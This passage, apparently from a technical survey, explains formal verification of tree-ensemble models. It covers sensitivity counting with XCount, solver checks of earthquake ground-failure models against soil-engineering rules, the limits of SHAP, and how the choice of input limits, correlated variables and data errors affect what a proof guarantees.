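XCount, the tool by Naik and colleagues, estimates such counts for models with too many cells to list. The user can limit how many thresholds the chosen variable may cross. With a limit of one, the count for $x_3$ drops from 9 to 6, because for a viewer with $x_3$ below 10, the output changes by a large amount only if $x_3$ crosses both thresholds.

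The tool relies on decision diagrams. These are flowcharts like decision trees, except that identical parts appear only once and several paths can lead to them. This often makes them much smaller than a full table, and a program can count the inputs that lead to a given outcome without going through them one by one. XCount proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every permitted pair of intervals for the chosen variable, such as "10 to 15" and "15 or more", and treats each pair as a separate problem.
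2. For each pair, it cuts off the branches that the two inputs can no longer reach. It then builds a diagram of the difference between the two outputs of each tree and adds these diagrams together.
3. It replaces each total difference with "yes" if it exceeds the required amount and with "no" otherwise, and counts the combinations of the other variables that lead to "yes".
4. It merges the results from all the pairs into one count.

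The last step is difficult because the same cell can appear in several pairs but must be counted only once. XCount keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells it has found. Before adding cells from a new pair, it removes any cells in the sample that also appear in that pair. When the sample gets too large, XCount randomly discards about half of it and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the total number of sensitive cells by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, 5,000 cells sampled at a rate of 1 in 1,024 give an estimate of about 5.1 million.

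Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate $\widehat{C}$ is close to the true count $C$ with high probability:

$$\Pr\big[(1 - \varepsilon)\,C \le \widehat{C} \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,C\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, not the earlier score threshold. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were 0.1 in the experiments, which limits the sample to around 6,600 cells. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

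Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. If XCount reports 0.8%, the true figure is between about 0.73% and 0.89% with at least 90% probability, so the model passes. But this is a percentage of cells, which vary greatly in size. A cell that contains half of all applicants counts as much as one that contains nobody, so 1% of cells may contain far more or far less than 1% of applicants.

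Counting is also much harder than finding one sensitive pair. XCount was tested on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory per problem, it solved 1,552 (49%). The best general-purpose counting program solved 721, and a method that used a single large decision diagram for the whole ensemble solved only 153. XCount's success rate fell below half once a model had more than about 400 thresholds.

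The study of regularisation on census data compared 78 combinations of tree depth, number of trees and chosen variable, each with four strengths of the penalty. A stronger penalty leaves fewer splits in the trees, so the model has fewer thresholds and fewer cells, and its count of sensitive cells could fall even if it were no less sensitive. To rule this out, Naik and colleagues divided the input space by the combined thresholds of all four models and counted each model's sensitive cells on the same grid. The number of sensitive cells still fell as the penalty increased.

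## A full example: models that predict ground failure in earthquakes

In the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, the shaking made loose, wet soil behave like a liquid, and in places the ground above it slid sideways. Engineers call this lateral spreading. It damages buried pipes and the foundations of bridges and buildings, and it is most likely near rivers, where the bank leaves the soil free to move on one side.

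Kumar trained models to predict which sites would spread, then used the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the models obey four rules based on soil engineering. The data cover 7,291 sites. Remote-sensing images show that the ground moved by more than 0.3 metres at 3,055 of them (42%), and these count as "yes". Each model receives four input variables:

| Variable | Range in the data |
|---|---|
| Groundwater depth | 0.37 to 6.05 m |
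| Distance to the nearest river | 0 to 3.29 km |
| Slope of the ground | 0 to 10.92% |
| Peak ground acceleration (strength of shaking) | 0.33 to 0.57 g |

Earlier results gave reason to distrust such models. In *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024) trained an XGBoost model on data from the same earthquake. The model was right at 84% of test sites, but it often predicted less spreading where the shaking was stronger.

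### Two kinds of model

Kumar's main XGBoost model has 100 trees of depth 5. The other kind of model is the explainable boosting machine, which adds up a constant $s_0$, one curve $f_j$ for each variable and a table $t_{jk}$ for some pairs of variables:

$$s = s_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} t_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

InterpretML's documentation page *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes each curve as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per term and adds them. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) gives an example with two variables and a constant of zero. The curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and the table for the pair contributes 0.25. The score is therefore 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 50.5%, and the answer is "yes".

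The training program builds each curve by adding up many small trees that test only that curve's variable. Each curve is therefore made of flat steps, and a solver can treat the whole model as a tree ensemble. An engineer can also plot the curves and look for steps that go the wrong way. But a model with four variables can have six tables as well as the four curves, and it is hard to tell by eye what all ten terms add up to at every possible site.

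### Four rules

Kumar chose rules of different kinds to try out the method:

| Rule | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | threshold | "no" wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m |
| Shaking | monotonicity | stronger shaking never lowers the score |
| Distance | joint | "no" wherever the river is more than 2.5 km away and shaking is below 0.35 g |
| Flat ground | joint | "no" wherever the distance rule applies and the slope is below 0.1% |

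The thresholds have some support. Earlier research found that liquefied soil has a negligible effect at the surface once groundwater is deeper than 3 to 4 metres, so the 5-metre threshold is cautious. No documented spreading in Christchurch reached 2.5 km from a river, and none occurred at less than 0.37 g. But these limits are for one city, and Kumar advises engineers elsewhere to set their own. The flat-ground rule follows from the distance rule, so any model that breaks it also breaks the distance rule. Kumar included it to show whether a violation persists where spreading is least plausible.

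Passing all four rules is no evidence that a model is useful, because a model that always predicts "no" would pass them and be right at 58% of the sites.

### From trees to a formula

For the solver, each tree becomes a nested if-then-else expression, in which $\text{If}(c, a, b)$ equals $a$ if condition $c$ is true and $b$ otherwise. Kumar illustrates this with two small trees, where $g$ is groundwater depth, $p$ is shaking and $\ell$ is distance:

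$$h_1 = \text{If}\big(g \ge 2.5,\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.05,\ -0.1),\ \text{If}(p \ge 0.42,\ 0.5,\ 0.3)\big)$$
$$h_2 = \text{If}(\ell \ge 1.0,\ -0.3,\ 0.2)$$

To check the groundwater rule, the solver looks for an input with $g > 5$ and $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. Since $g$ is above 2.5, the first tree can only return −0.1 or 0.05, which leaves four cases:

| | River closer than 1 km | River 1 km away or more |
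|---|---|---|
| Shaking below 0.42 g | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Shaking of 0.42 g or more | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Kumar's calculation ends at a score of 0.25, which a site has, for example, with groundwater at 5.5 m, a river 0.5 km away and shaking of 0.45 g. The model gives this site a 56% chance of spreading, which breaks the rule.

The formula for the real XGBoost model has the same form but contains 2,380 leaves. The formula for an explainable boosting machine is longer, with about 26,000 if-then-else steps. Kumar matched XGBoost's 32-bit arithmetic and confirmed every counterexample by running it through the actual model.

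### What the solver found

| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no constraints | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, three variables constrained | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| Boosting machine, no constraints | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| Boosting machine, shaking constrained | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
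| Boosting machine, all four constrained | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

The solver refuted each rule for the unconstrained XGBoost model within a second. In one counterexample, raising the shaking from 0.42 to 0.52 g lowered the score by 0.15. In another, the model predicted spreading with a probability of 54% at a flat site 2.501 km from the river with shaking of 0.33 g. The boosting machines took longer to check, and one check of the distance rule took 22 minutes.

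Kumar also tested the XGBoost model for violations of the distance rule on a grid with 200 values per variable. The 1.6 billion runs took about three minutes and revealed no violations, while the solver found its counterexample in 0.19 seconds. The failing sites lie on almost level ground in a strip 5 metres wide, between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the river, and the grid's distances were about 17 metres apart.

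The same result shows that a verdict can depend heavily on the chosen limit. If that strip contains all the violations, as Kumar's description implies, a limit of 2.51 km would have changed the verdict from "broken" to "proved". The groundwater violation is much less sensitive to the limit. Kumar tried limits from 3 to 6 metres, and the model broke the rule at every one. The counterexample for 6 metres would have been enough, because a site with groundwater that deep also breaks the rule at every lower limit.

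### A direction is not a level

Kumar's constrained models use a training option that forces a model to be monotone in chosen variables. The user sets one number per variable, as described in XGBoost's documentation page *Monotonic Constraints*. For Kumar's XGBoost model, the setting amounts to (−1, −1, 0, 1), which means the score can only fall as groundwater depth or distance increases, can rise or fall with slope, and can only rise with shaking. During training, XGBoost rejects splits that violate a constraint and limits the values of later leaves so that they can't violate it either.

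Kumar's two small trees already satisfy all three constraints. In the first tree, deeper groundwater lowers the output from 0.3 to −0.1 or from 0.5 to 0.05, and stronger shaking raises it. In the second, greater distance lowers the output. But the model still breaks the groundwater rule, because at some sites the score starts too high for deep groundwater to bring it below zero. Subtracting 0.25 from every score would fix this without changing the direction in which any input moves the score.

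The same thing happened to the boosting machine with all four variables constrained. Its counterexample is a site 3 metres from a river with groundwater at 5.003 m, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, where the model predicts spreading with a probability of 50.3%. Kumar describes this as a violation by a thin margin, but the solver returns any violation, not necessarily the worst one. Stronger shaking never lowers this model's score, so the same site at 0.57 g has at least the same probability and perhaps a much higher one. For the unconstrained XGBoost model, Kumar reports one counterexample to the groundwater rule at 52% and another at 91%. Maximising the score over all sites with deep groundwater would give the true margin.

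### Monotonicity one tree at a time

The shaking rule compares two sites, so checking it directly requires two copies of the model. The direct check took 480 seconds for the constrained XGBoost model. Kumar found a shortcut that took 0.6 seconds, in which the solver checks each of the 100 trees separately. Each check is small, and if no tree's output falls when shaking rises, the sum of the outputs can't fall either.

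This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one tree's output rises by 2 when shaking passes 0.4 g and another's falls by 1 at the same point. The second tree fails its check, but the sum rises by 1. A failed check therefore doesn't show whether the whole model is monotone, which only the check with two copies can determine. The shortcut suits models trained with constraints because the training program makes each tree monotone.

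In the table of results, Kumar reports that the unconstrained boosting machine breaks the shaking rule because its curve for shaking has 272 falling segments. This doesn't prove a violation, since the tables for pairs of variables could in principle make up for every fall. A separate test gives better evidence. Kumar chose 120 combinations of the other variables and raised the shaking step by step. For the unconstrained boosting machines, the score fell somewhere in 116 of the 120 combinations, and any such fall is a counterexample to the rule.

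Kumar used these 120 profiles to compare 33 variants of the models, with different numbers and depths of trees and different numbers of paired terms. All the constrained variants passed on every profile. Passing does not prove compliance for the variants that Kumar did not check with the solver or term by term, and the test covered only the shaking rule. The finding that no variant combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance therefore rests on sampling, although the violations it found are certain.

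### Verifying, fixing and verifying again

Kumar proposes a cycle in which an engineer trains a model for accuracy, verifies it, studies the counterexamples, repairs the model and verifies it again. The second check is essential because a repair may not do what the engineer expects. In this case, constraining three variables of the XGBoost model seemed a sensible response to the first violations, but it fixed only those of the shaking rule.

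The cycle never produced a model that passed all four rules, but clamping the output, which Kumar mentions as a possible extension, would have. The repair would start with the XGBoost model with three constrained variables and replace every positive score with zero wherever groundwater is deeper than 5 m or the distance rule applies. The model would then always answer "no" in those regions, which satisfies the groundwater, distance and flat-ground rules. It would also still satisfy the shaking rule. The distance rule lowers scores only where shaking is below 0.35 g, and the groundwater rule caps scores equally at all levels of shaking, so stronger shaking still couldn't reduce the score. However, the cap would change nothing outside the regions named in the rules, so a site with groundwater at 4.99 m would get the same doubtful score as before.

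*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) built a similar cycle into training five years earlier. The training program adds one tree, and a verifier then looks for a counterexample. Each counterexample becomes a constraint that rules it out, and the program adjusts the model to satisfy the constraints. It adds the next tree only when the verifier finds no more counterexamples. If the program can satisfy the constraints every time, the finished model has the required properties by construction.

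Engineers can also edit a boosting machine by hand, as Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje did in 2026. Their model included elevation as a fifth variable. They replaced the curves for groundwater and shaking with smooth curves that only rise or only fall, replaced the curve for distance with a single step, and overwrote the parts of three tables for pairs of variables that deviated most from physical expectations. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%, a much smaller loss than Kumar's constraints caused. They didn't verify the edited model. They also left the table for elevation and shaking unchanged, although it was the most influential term in the original model, so stronger shaking could still lower the score.

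The developers of the software generally prefer repairs after training too. InterpretML's reference page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* warns that a model trained under a monotonicity constraint may compensate through a correlated variable. In *Monotone models*, a discussion started by the user Garve, Rich Caruana gives the extreme case of data that contain the same variable twice. If only one copy is constrained, the model can undo the constraint's effect through the other. A verifier would still prove monotonicity in the constrained copy, because the property holds the other copy fixed. The developers make an exception for physical systems that are known to be monotone, which arguably includes this one. Their own tool for repairs after training corrects the curves but not the paired tables, so they advise leaving out any table that involves the variable.

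### The same fault seen through SHAP

SHAP estimates each variable's contribution to a prediction. It starts from the model's average output, adds the variables' values one by one, and records how much each changes the expected output. These changes depend on the order in which the values are added, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

Hsiao and colleagues' 2024 study works through an example with a risk score from 0 to 100. The average is 50 and the site in question scores 60. Revealing the distance to the river first raises the expected score from 50 to 70. Revealing it after the shaking raises it from 5 to 50, after the groundwater depth from 20 to 45, and after both from 40 to 60. Distance comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its SHAP value is

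$$\frac{20 + 20 + 45 + 25 + 20 + 20}{6} = 25$$

The same calculation gives −10 for shaking and −5 for groundwater, and the three values add up to 10, the difference between the site and the average.

Kumar applied SHAP to the counterexample that the unconstrained XGBoost model gave a probability of 91%, which is a score of 2.31. The answer should be "no", because groundwater at the site is 5.65 m deep. SHAP assigned 1.67 of the score to distance, 0.61 to shaking, 0.52 to slope and −0.12 to groundwater, so the variable that makes the prediction a violation contributed least. An engineer who read this explanation might well accept the prediction, since the site is fairly steep and the shaking was strong.

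SHAP's arithmetic is correct. Groundwater does lower the score, but with the other contributions unchanged, it would have to contribute −2.43, about twenty times as much as it does, to bring the score down to zero. Someone who already had the groundwater rule in mind could take groundwater's low rank as a warning, but the explanation contains no rule to compare the prediction with. The solver proves only that some sites with deep groundwater break the rule.

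Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show how SHAP can give no importance to a variable that matters. One of their models has two variables that are each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1, 1)$, $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, whatever the value of $x_2$. Yet the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0, because revealing it before $x_2$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two effects cancel. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is 0.25. A formal abductive explanation would contain only $x_1$. Létoffé and colleagues propose computing the scores from such logical explanations instead of from averages.

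Hsiao and colleagues first found the fault in the earthquake models in 2024, using SHAP. When they plotted the contribution of shaking for all sites together, it fell at high levels of shaking. The solver adds a specific pair of inputs that shows the fault and, after a repair, can prove that the fault is gone.

### What the lost accuracy shows

Constraining three variables lowered the XGBoost model's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points. Constraining all four lowered the boosting machine's accuracy by 12.9 points, and the constraint on shaking alone accounted for 9.6 of those. Kumar describes this loss as accuracy given up for physical consistency, and says that a gap of 10 to 15 points persists whatever the settings. The ranges reported for the 33 variants don't quite fit that claim. The constrained XGBoost models all scored between 68.3% and 70.0%. The least accurate unconstrained one scored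 74.0%, so its gap is at most 6 points, while the most accurate scored 84.2%, a gap of at least 14.

The loss is weak evidence of how much the other three rules would reduce accuracy. Constraints apply across the whole range of a variable, while the distance rule covers a small region of the input space with only four training sites. None of the four spread, so predicting "no" there doesn't reduce accuracy on them. Four sites are also too few to show whether the rule is right, so it rests on engineering judgement.

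Monotonicity constraints have reduced performance much less in credit models. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) compared models with and without the constraints on five credit datasets, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%, and usually by less than 0.2% on large datasets. When Hsiao and colleagues edited their earthquake model by hand, its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.80, or about 9%.

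Part of such a loss can come from the training software. According to XGBoost's documentation, constraints may make trees unnecessarily shallow under some of its training methods. But the boosting machines lost about as much as the XGBoost models, which suggests that the data is a cause. In the 2024 study, 83% of the training sites with shaking above 0.52 g did not spread. One strongly shaken area without spreading lies much higher than the rest and farther from the river. Kumar's models don't use elevation as an input, so they may use strong shaking to recognize sites in that area, which a constraint on shaking would prevent.

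Hsiao and colleagues (2026) suggest that soil type may be another missing factor. The evidence is weak so far, because adding four soil measurements in 2024 neither improved accuracy nor removed the odd pattern.

If shaking serves as a stand-in for location, the unconstrained models' advantage may not carry over to other earthquakes. Kumar's test sites are a random fifth of the same 7,291 sites, so a pattern specific to this earthquake improves predictions on the test sites as much as on the training sites. The next earthquake will shake different parts of the city most strongly, and a model that predicts lower risk where shaking is strong could then be wrong where the danger is greatest. Testing the constrained and unconstrained models on a second earthquake would show whether the constraints make predictions worse.

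## What a proved property says about real inputs

Suppose an engineer repairs the earthquake model until it obeys all four of Kumar's rules. The engineer would then like to argue as follows:

1. The model has the property.
2. A model with the property behaves safely.
3. Every real input lies in the domain that the verifier checked.
4. Therefore the model is safe to use.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but a verifier supports only the premise that the model has the property. It cannot settle whether the property amounts to safe behaviour or whether real inputs stay inside the domain, because those depend on facts about soil, applicants and measuring instruments.

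### Stable is not correct

A model that refuses every loan application passes every stability check, because its prediction never changes. *Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues) therefore distinguishes stability from robustness. It calls a model stable at an input if no permitted change alters the prediction, which many papers call local robustness, and robust only if the prediction is also correct. A tester can then count the test examples on which the model is robust in this sense. *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani) also reports measures that combine stability with correctness.

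By this count, the model that always refuses does well only on applicants who should have been refused. But the count requires correct answers, which exist only for past cases.

Stability can even guarantee a mistake. Suppose a model detects fever, and its answer for a patient at 38 °C is proved stable under changes of up to 1.5 degrees either way. That interval contains both 36.5 and 39.5 °C, so the model must give a healthy patient and a feverish one the same answer. Stability makes sense only for changes too small to matter, so the value of the proof depends on how the limits are chosen.

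Threshold rules avoid this problem, but they work only where somebody knows the answer in advance, and there the model is needed least.

### People choose the limits

The loan model described earlier wrongly refuses anyone who earns between $61,803.50 and $61,804.50. An applicant has a recorded income of $61,800. If the lender rounds incomes to the nearest dollar, the true figure is within 50 cents of the record, and a verifier proves that rounding can't have affected the answer. If the lender rounds to the nearest ten dollars, the true figure may be as high as $61,805, and the verifier finds a violation for the same model and applicant.

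Measurement error is a better basis for a limit than a round number, but when several variables are uncertain, each limit has to be wider to give the same overall coverage. Suppose a groundwater gauge is accurate to within 0.1 m in 95% of readings. A proof for changes of up to 0.1 m then covers the true depth 95% of the time. With twenty such instruments and independent errors, all twenty true values lie within their limits only $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time. To cover all twenty values 95% of the time, each interval has to cover 99.7% of its instrument's errors, which makes it about 50% wider if the errors follow a normal distribution.

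For a camera, the natural limits are angles and light levels, which someone has to translate into pixel values. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani rotate each image in small steps and record the lowest and highest value of every pixel. In their example, a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image turns through 5 degrees. Widening that range by 1 at each end to allow for lighting changes gives an interval from 0 to 7. The intervals for all pixels form a box, which a tree verifier can check.

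In both case studies, even models trained on deliberately altered images were unstable. But the box of pixel intervals includes combinations of values that no rotation produces, so instability within it doesn't prove that a tilted road sign would fool the model. A pixel could also leave its interval at an angle between two sampled angles, so a proof of stability might not cover every real rotated image.

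Research papers often set limits on input changes in order to compare methods. Calzavara and colleagues allowed changes of 3% of a variable's range on one dataset and 20% on another, because the same change can be too weak an attack on one model and too strong on another. This is sensible for that purpose, but the resulting percentages don't measure how safe a model is in use.

Global checks also need limits, which people often take from the smallest and largest values in the data. The domain then depends on the two most extreme records, which are also the most likely to contain typing errors. Cutting off the top and bottom 1% removes the errors but also leaves some real people outside the domain.

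### Variables that move together

A verifier that changes an applicant's occupation but holds income fixed may check unrealistic combinations, such as a surgeon on a cleaner's wage. Such combinations are common in practice. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, 2021) found that up to 82% of the misleading inputs that leading attack programs generate for network-intrusion and phishing detectors broke rules that real inputs obey. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an impossible web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites.

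A property proved for every input in the box holds for all the possible applicants in it, even if much of the box consists of impossible ones. A violation matters less when it involves an impossible applicant.

A proof about a single variable is more dangerous, because it can miss a change that occurs in practice. Suppose a model takes income and the ratio of debt to income as separate variables, and approves applicants who earn at least 25,000 dollars and have a ratio of at most 35%. An applicant reports an income of 40,000 dollars and owes 12,000, a ratio of 30%. A verifier that lets income vary by 10,000 dollars either way, with the ratio held at 30%, proves that the approval stands. But if the applicant really earns 30,000 dollars, the ratio is 40%, and the model would have refused the application had it received both correct values.

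The remedy is to verify the calculation together with the model, so that the solver varies income and debt and computes the ratio from them. This is fairly easy for a tree, because the test "debt divided by income is at most 0.35" is the same as "debt is at most 0.35 times income" for any positive income, and MILP and SMT solvers accept such linear conditions. Tools that rely on box-shaped cells can't use this condition directly, because its boundary cuts diagonally across the boxes.

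No formula exists for looser connections, such as the one between occupation and income. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a program to search the data for combinations that rarely or never occur. They allow a few exceptions so that one malformed record doesn't prevent the program from finding a good rule. Many researchers write the rules by hand instead. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews 14 studies that did so. According to the review, incomplete rules let impossible inputs through, and badly chosen ones exclude too much. Excluding too much is the worse error for a proof. If a program learns from the data that nobody under 25 earns more than 100,000 dollars and adds this as a constraint, the proof no longer covers applicants under 25 who do.

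### Counterexamples close to the data

Varshney and colleagues ran into the same problem in sensitivity checks on tree ensembles. When they checked whether a model trained on US census data was sensitive to sex, an ordinary search returned a pair of inputs describing an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay and has $10,585 in capital gains. Their tool, SViM, can search for more realistic pairs in two ways.

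One is to score each pair by how common its values are. For each variable $j$, $\pi_j(x_j)$ is the share of the data that lies between the same two thresholds as $x_j$. The solver looks for the sensitive pair with the highest product:

$$u(x, x') = \prod_j \pi_j(x_j)\,\pi_j(x'_j)$$

It works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum that a MILP solver can maximise. Multiplying the shares treats the variables as independent. Suppose a dataset covers 500 men and 500 women, and records 400 of the men and none of the women as husbands. The formula gives a female husband a likelihood of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, the same as a male husband. Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that the score works less well when variables depend strongly on each other.

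The other way is to exclude empty boxes. An SMT solver searches for boxes, defined by up to three variables, that contain no record in the data, such as "female and husband" in this example. The main search then avoids these boxes. SViM uses at most 1,500 of them, and a single mistaken record inside a box keeps that box in the search.

To judge the results, they measured how far each pair was from the nearest record in the data, using only the variables that the pair holds fixed. Everyone in a cell gets the same score, so they measured from the record to the nearest part of the cell instead of to the pair.

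| Search | Average distance from the data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 |
| Excluding empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Preferring common values | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The combined method found a closer pair than the ordinary search in about 87% of cases and a more distant one in about 12%. On images of handwritten digits, the ordinary search produced two meaningless blobs, while the combined method produced a recognisable 3 that the model classified as an 8 after 20 pixels were changed.

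A pair can be close to the data in this sense and still be impossible. The new census pair for sex describes a self-employed 46-year-old with a doctorate who works 50 hours a week, which is much more believable. But both the man and the woman are recorded as husbands, because the check changes only sex. The reported distance of 0.11 can't reflect this because it leaves out sex. To compare a husband with a wife, a lender has to let the relationship variable change too.

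### What a restricted proof leaves out

Preferring common values doesn't weaken a proof, because the solver still reports a sensitive pair if any exists, however strange. Excluding boxes weakens the proof, which then shows only that no sensitive pair exists outside them. An applicant inside an excluded box may get a different answer because of sex, and the tool will not report it.

A box with no records in the sample may well contain people in the population. If nobody in a sample of 1,000 falls in a box chosen beforehand, up to about 0.3% of the population could still belong there (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 of every million applicants. SViM chooses boxes because they are empty and may exclude hundreds of them, so the total share of people excluded could be much larger. People with unusual combinations of characteristics are the most likely to fall into these boxes, and they are among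 those a fairness check should protect.

The same trade-off exists for neural networks. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), counterexamples to global properties of image classifiers are often random noise. The paper uses an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce the data, to keep the search near recognisable images.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) makes the restriction measurable. It uses a second network to estimate how densely the data fill each part of the input space. This network is built from linear pieces so that solvers for ReLU networks can handle it. The user chooses a share, say 99%, and the verifier checks only the densest region that holds 99% of the probability. The proof then omits the other 1%, but that figure depends on the density network's estimates, which were learned from the same limited data. If the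 network underestimates how common some kind of applicant is, the proof may not cover them, and the user can't tell this from the verdict.

### Local proofs and the luck of the test set

Local checks avoid impossible inputs by staying near real ones. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) states the assumption behind this, that inputs close to the test set are reasonable. The usual summary of these checks is the share of test examples for which a verifier proves the property.

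Calzavara and colleagues point out that this share depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. In their illustration, a small tree is right on nine out of ten examples in each of two very similar test sets. It is robust on seven examples in one set but only four in the other, where more points lie close to a threshold. They then replaced every example in real test sets with a random neighbour, repeating this 100 times. For one diabetes model with seven trees, robustness was 70.1% on the most favourable of these test sets and 63.0% on the least favourable. Accuracy on the same two sets differed by only about four points.

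Their alternative is resilience. A model is resilient at a test example if it is robust there and also stable at every input in a neighbourhood around it. Their illustrative tree shows the difference:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} + & \text{if } x_1 \le 10 \text{ and } x_2 \le 5, \text{ or } x_1 > 10 \text{ and } x_2 \le 8 \\ - & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an attacker can change either variable by up to 1, and the neighbourhood extends 0.5 in each direction. At $(6, 6.3)$ the tree outputs "−", and no permitted change brings $x_2$ down to 5, so the tree is robust there if "−" is correct. But it is not resilient there, because the neighbour $(6, 5.9)$ is unstable. Lowering that neighbour's $x_2$ to 4.9 changes the output. At $(6, 6.8)$ the neighbourhood extends down only to $x_2 = 6.3$, so the tree is resilient there.

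Checking this requires a map of the unstable inputs. Calzavara and colleagues compute one from the model alone, without any test data:

1. For each leaf, the program records which inputs reach it unchanged and which reach it only after a permitted change.
2. Where inputs that normally reach one leaf can be pushed to a leaf with a different answer, it marks them as possibly unstable. In the example, for $x_1$ up to 9, these are the inputs with $x_2$ between 4 and 6.
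3. For an ensemble, it collects the marked areas of all the trees, cuts them into smaller boxes and removes every box in which the majority vote can't change.

The program can stop at any time. The remaining boxes contain every unstable input and perhaps some stable ones, so the estimate of resilience may be too low but never too high.

On a dataset about electric motors, one tree was right on every test example and robust on 93.3% of them, but its estimated resilience was only 39.9%. Taking the worst of 100 random neighbours for each example lowered its robustness to 40.1%, so the estimate was not overly cautious. A tree trained to resist attacks was equally accurate and robust on 99.9% of the examples, with a resilience of at least 99.3%. The two trees therefore differed much more in resilience than in ordinary robustness.

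Resilience still depends on the choice of limits. Suppose every variable may change by up to $\delta$ and the neighbourhood extends by $\epsilon$. If the model is stable throughout the neighbourhood, each input in it has the same prediction as everything within $\delta$ of that input. Moving from neighbour to neighbour in small steps shows that the whole box of half-width $\delta + \epsilon$ must have a single prediction, so an ordinary robustness check with limit $\delta + \epsilon$ would give the same result. In the motor example, an attacker could change one variable by 20% of its range, and the neighbourhood extended by 3% of the range in every variable. Adding the neighbourhood more than halved the share of examples that passed.

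The map covers all inputs and has to be computed only once, but computing it is slow. Mapping an ensemble of 17 shallow trees took about 16 minutes, while SViM handles hundreds of trees when it only has to find one sensitive pair. Early experiments on handwritten digits suggested that the method would struggle with so many variables.

The map can also serve as a guard, like the safe regions that Grese and Pasareanu describe. The system then answers only where the model is provably stable and otherwise reports that it has no reliable answer. For one tree that classifies RNA sequences, the guard would withhold about half of the tree's correct answers, because the tree was right on 87.4% of test examples but only 43.3% were both right and in the provably stable area.

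### When the population changes

Resilience covers examples from the same population as the test set, but next year's applicants may come from a different one. A global proof that a model is monotone over the whole domain still holds if the population changes, whereas an accuracy figure may not. A simple range check can ensure that the model only decides on inputs inside that domain, by sending all others to a person.

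But a property may still hold outside the range of the training data even though the model is useless there. The thresholds in a tree normally lie between values in the training data. The Christchurch data contain no shaking above 0.57 g, so a tree ensemble trained on them gives a site the same score at 0.8 g as at 0.57 g. A proof of monotonicity over the range of the data therefore extends to all stronger shaking, but only because the score no longer changes. The slope of a ReLU network can still change outside the range, so a proof over that range doesn't extend beyond it.

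A range check cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs still look normal. In a recession, for example, borrowers with the same income and debt may be more likely to default. Every proof about the model would still hold, but its predictions would be too optimistic. Only comparing them with actual defaults would reveal the error.

### Errors before the data reach the model

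A verifier starts from the numbers the model receives. Suppose the model expects groundwater depth in metres, but a contractor records it in feet. Water at 1.6 metres, which is dangerously shallow, enters the model as 5.25, and a range check accepts this because it lies within the range of the data. The groundwater rule applies to every depth above 5, so a model proved to obey it is certain to answer "no" wrongly, where an unverified model would only be likely to. Widening the verified limits to cover such errors wouldn't help, because a model that gave the same answer for 1.6 and 5.25 metres would have to ignore most of the information in groundwater depth. A comparison with neighbouring wells might catch the error.

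Missing values cause a similar problem. Varshney and colleagues removed incomplete rows before training, but their realistic pair for a diabetes model has a skin thickness and an insulin level of zero. These zeros almost certainly stand for missing measurements. The nearest real record contains them too, so staying close to the data reproduced its fault.

A proof for every number in an interval doesn't cover missing values. When a value is missing, XGBoost follows a default branch at each split on that variable, and these branches can lead to a combination of leaves that no number would reach. The verifier therefore has to treat "missing" as one more possible value of the variable.

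### Attackers who ignore the limits

Limits based on measurement error cover accidental changes, but an attacker has no reason to stay within them. *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese, 2022) gives the example of a married customer who realises that a loan model favours unmarried people and claims to be unmarried. The lie changes one variable completely and leaves the others unchanged, so a proof for small changes to all variables doesn't cover it. The researchers argue that measuring changes by mathematical distance suits images but not loan applications.

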